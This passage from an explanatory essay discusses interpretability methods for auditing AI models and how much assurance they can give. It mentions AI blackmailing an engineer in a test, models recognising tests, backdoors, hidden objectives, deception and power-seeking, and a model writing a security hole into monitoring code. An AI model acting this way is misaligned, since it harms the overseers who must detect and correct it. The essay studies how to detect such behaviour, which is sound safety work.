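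Auditors then have to rely on samples. In a test that gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness that this was a test than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom included the relevant passage. If 1% of a transcript's tokens contain a sign of something, a random 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger.

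With these readers, nobody has to complete a list or label its entries, but auditors have to trust another AI model's descriptions. Those descriptions can support a judgement that something looks wrong and should be investigated, but auditors learn little when the descriptions contain nothing alarming.

### How much assurance to aim for

Few people in the field now argue for a guarantee based on a full list of features. Researchers disagree about how close interpretability can get to such a guarantee, and whether full understanding is still worth pursuing.

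In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set one of the field's more ambitious goals, which is that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and that developers could repeat after each attempt at treatment. He argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, just as nobody can identify a terrorist simply by asking. He would bet strongly that such a scan will be possible within five to ten years, but he worries that very powerful AI will arrive first.

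Amodei's goal doesn't require a complete catalogue. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and Anthropic had found only 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. But a scan that detects most problems doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If auditors initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, a clean scan should lower their estimate to about 9%. That estimate also depends on the 90% figure being right, and researchers can measure it only on problems they already know about, usually because they planted them.

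Anthropic's 2026 work is more like a diagnostic scan than an inventory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its summary for general readers, the company writes that SAEs and similar tools have taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Researchers still have to interpret their output, and the plain-language tool is meant to save them that work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved further from the original plan. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, said it had stopped aiming for complete understanding. His main example was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another was enough to make the model less aware of being tested. He called the ambitious approach useless there, which seems too harsh because a dictionary had helped the auditors notice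 the change.

Nanda's team now works on what he calls proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and resemble something that will matter for safety later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of its new approach, recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or probes, and designing new ones only if those fail. By this standard, Nanda judges SAEs to be quite good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept. Interpretability can also help after an incident, for example in finding out whether a model that wrote a security hole into monitoring code was confused or acting deliberately.

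He doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety alone, but there is a case for using it as one layer among several. If three kinds of audit each miss half of all dangerous models, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous model in eight gets past all three. If they all miss the same models, half get through. Reading a model's activations can add to a behavioural test because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. But both methods would miss a disposition that stays inactive on all the auditors' text, so their failures are not fully independent.

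Defenders of ambitious interpretability think this gives up too soon. Leo Gao and his colleagues write that their ultimate goal is still to understand a model's computations fully. They argue that circuits built from dictionaries may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose, and that weight-sparse models avoid this by being simple enough to understand down to single connections. The work on individual weights and weight decomposition continued this programme in 2026.

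A reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measure of performance. That objection applies especially to enumerative safety, which was meant to find dangers nobody had thought to measure, whereas a proxy task usually has a known answer. But Nanda recalls that his team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve the reconstruction scores of SAEs and learned little about whether the technique was useful. Proxy tasks at least exposed the problem, and the same kind of testing led to his favourable view of SAEs for generating hypotheses.

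Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives. They propose a way to start using internal evidence before the field settles this dispute. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a linear probe, an experiment showing which parts of the model the refusal depends on, and a comparison from before and after safety training. An independent body would repeat all three with a fixed amount of computing and publish the results, including any failures. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

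None of this requires a catalogue. The authors admit that each of their three kinds of evidence could mislead, and they rely on agreement among them. However, the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a prepared set of examples, so it could confirm that a model refuses certain requests but not that it has no hidden objective. The authors would revise their view if behavioural tests began to detect hidden objectives routinely before release, or if the three kinds of evidence were no better than good tests at distinguishing aligned from misaligned models. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.
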